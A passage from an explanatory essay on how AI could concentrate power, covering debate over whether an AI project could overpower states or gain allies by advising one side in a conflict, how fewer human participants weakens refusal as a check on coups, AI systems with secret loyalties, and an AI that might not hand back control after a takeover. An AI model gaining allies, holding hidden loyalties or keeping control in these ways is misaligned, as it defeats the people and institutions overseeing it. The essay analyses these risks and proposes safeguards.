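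Competing with a state is different, because states can use force. In a discussion KatjaGrace led, a reader objected that an AI project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could steal from it or target a few critical institutions. Christiano replied that war also requires large investments in people and equipment. He thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal without serious consequences.

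Another reader brought up the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since become known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI could find allies too, by advising one side in a human conflict. If so, its power would depend more on persuading people to work with it than on replacing specialists.

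### People who can refuse

Human specialists make a project slower and more expensive, but they also have to agree to take part. Anyone who wants to use a large organisation to do something illegal has to recruit people, persuade them and keep them quiet, and any of them can refuse, leave or go to the police. Bostrom pointed out that an AI system made of loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

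Suppose a plan needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, there is only an 8% chance that all 50 go along with it. If AI reduces the number of people to five, the chance rises to 77%. Copies of one model are a poor replacement for the other 45 people, because the copies would probably make similar decisions. They would stop the plan if the model reliably refused, but would provide no check if it reliably complied.

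Leaders who attempt a coup have traditionally needed soldiers, officials and experts to cooperate. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this check on small groups that want to seize power in a country, because a head of state or the head of an AI company might need very few people if AI could do most of the work. They were especially worried about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. They proposed training AI to obey the law instead of an individual, having outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

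A group that tried to use AI to take over a country would face several obstacles. People still do most physical work, including most policing and fighting, so the group would need capable robots or many willing humans. Its opponents would probably have AI as well, and could use it to detect the plot. The group would also have to trust its own system, since an AI strong enough to take over a country might not hand over control afterwards. That risk might deter a careful group, but everyone else would be little better off if the AI kept control.

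The human check is also less reliable than the calculation suggests. Many people go along with a plan because their colleagues do. Coups succeeded long before AI, and at Boeing, people raised concerns about MCAS but the aircraft still went into service. Refusal works best when the person refusing is hard to replace or can go to somebody with the power to act.

The same problem could arise on a smaller scale in ordinary companies. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes firms with human directors, some human workers, and almost no human managers. Patel warns that AI managers would have full information about such a company while its shareholders had almost none. Directors today sometimes learn about fraud because an accountant or engineer tells them. With AI in those jobs, directors would have to rely on outside inspections or on the AI systems to report fraud.
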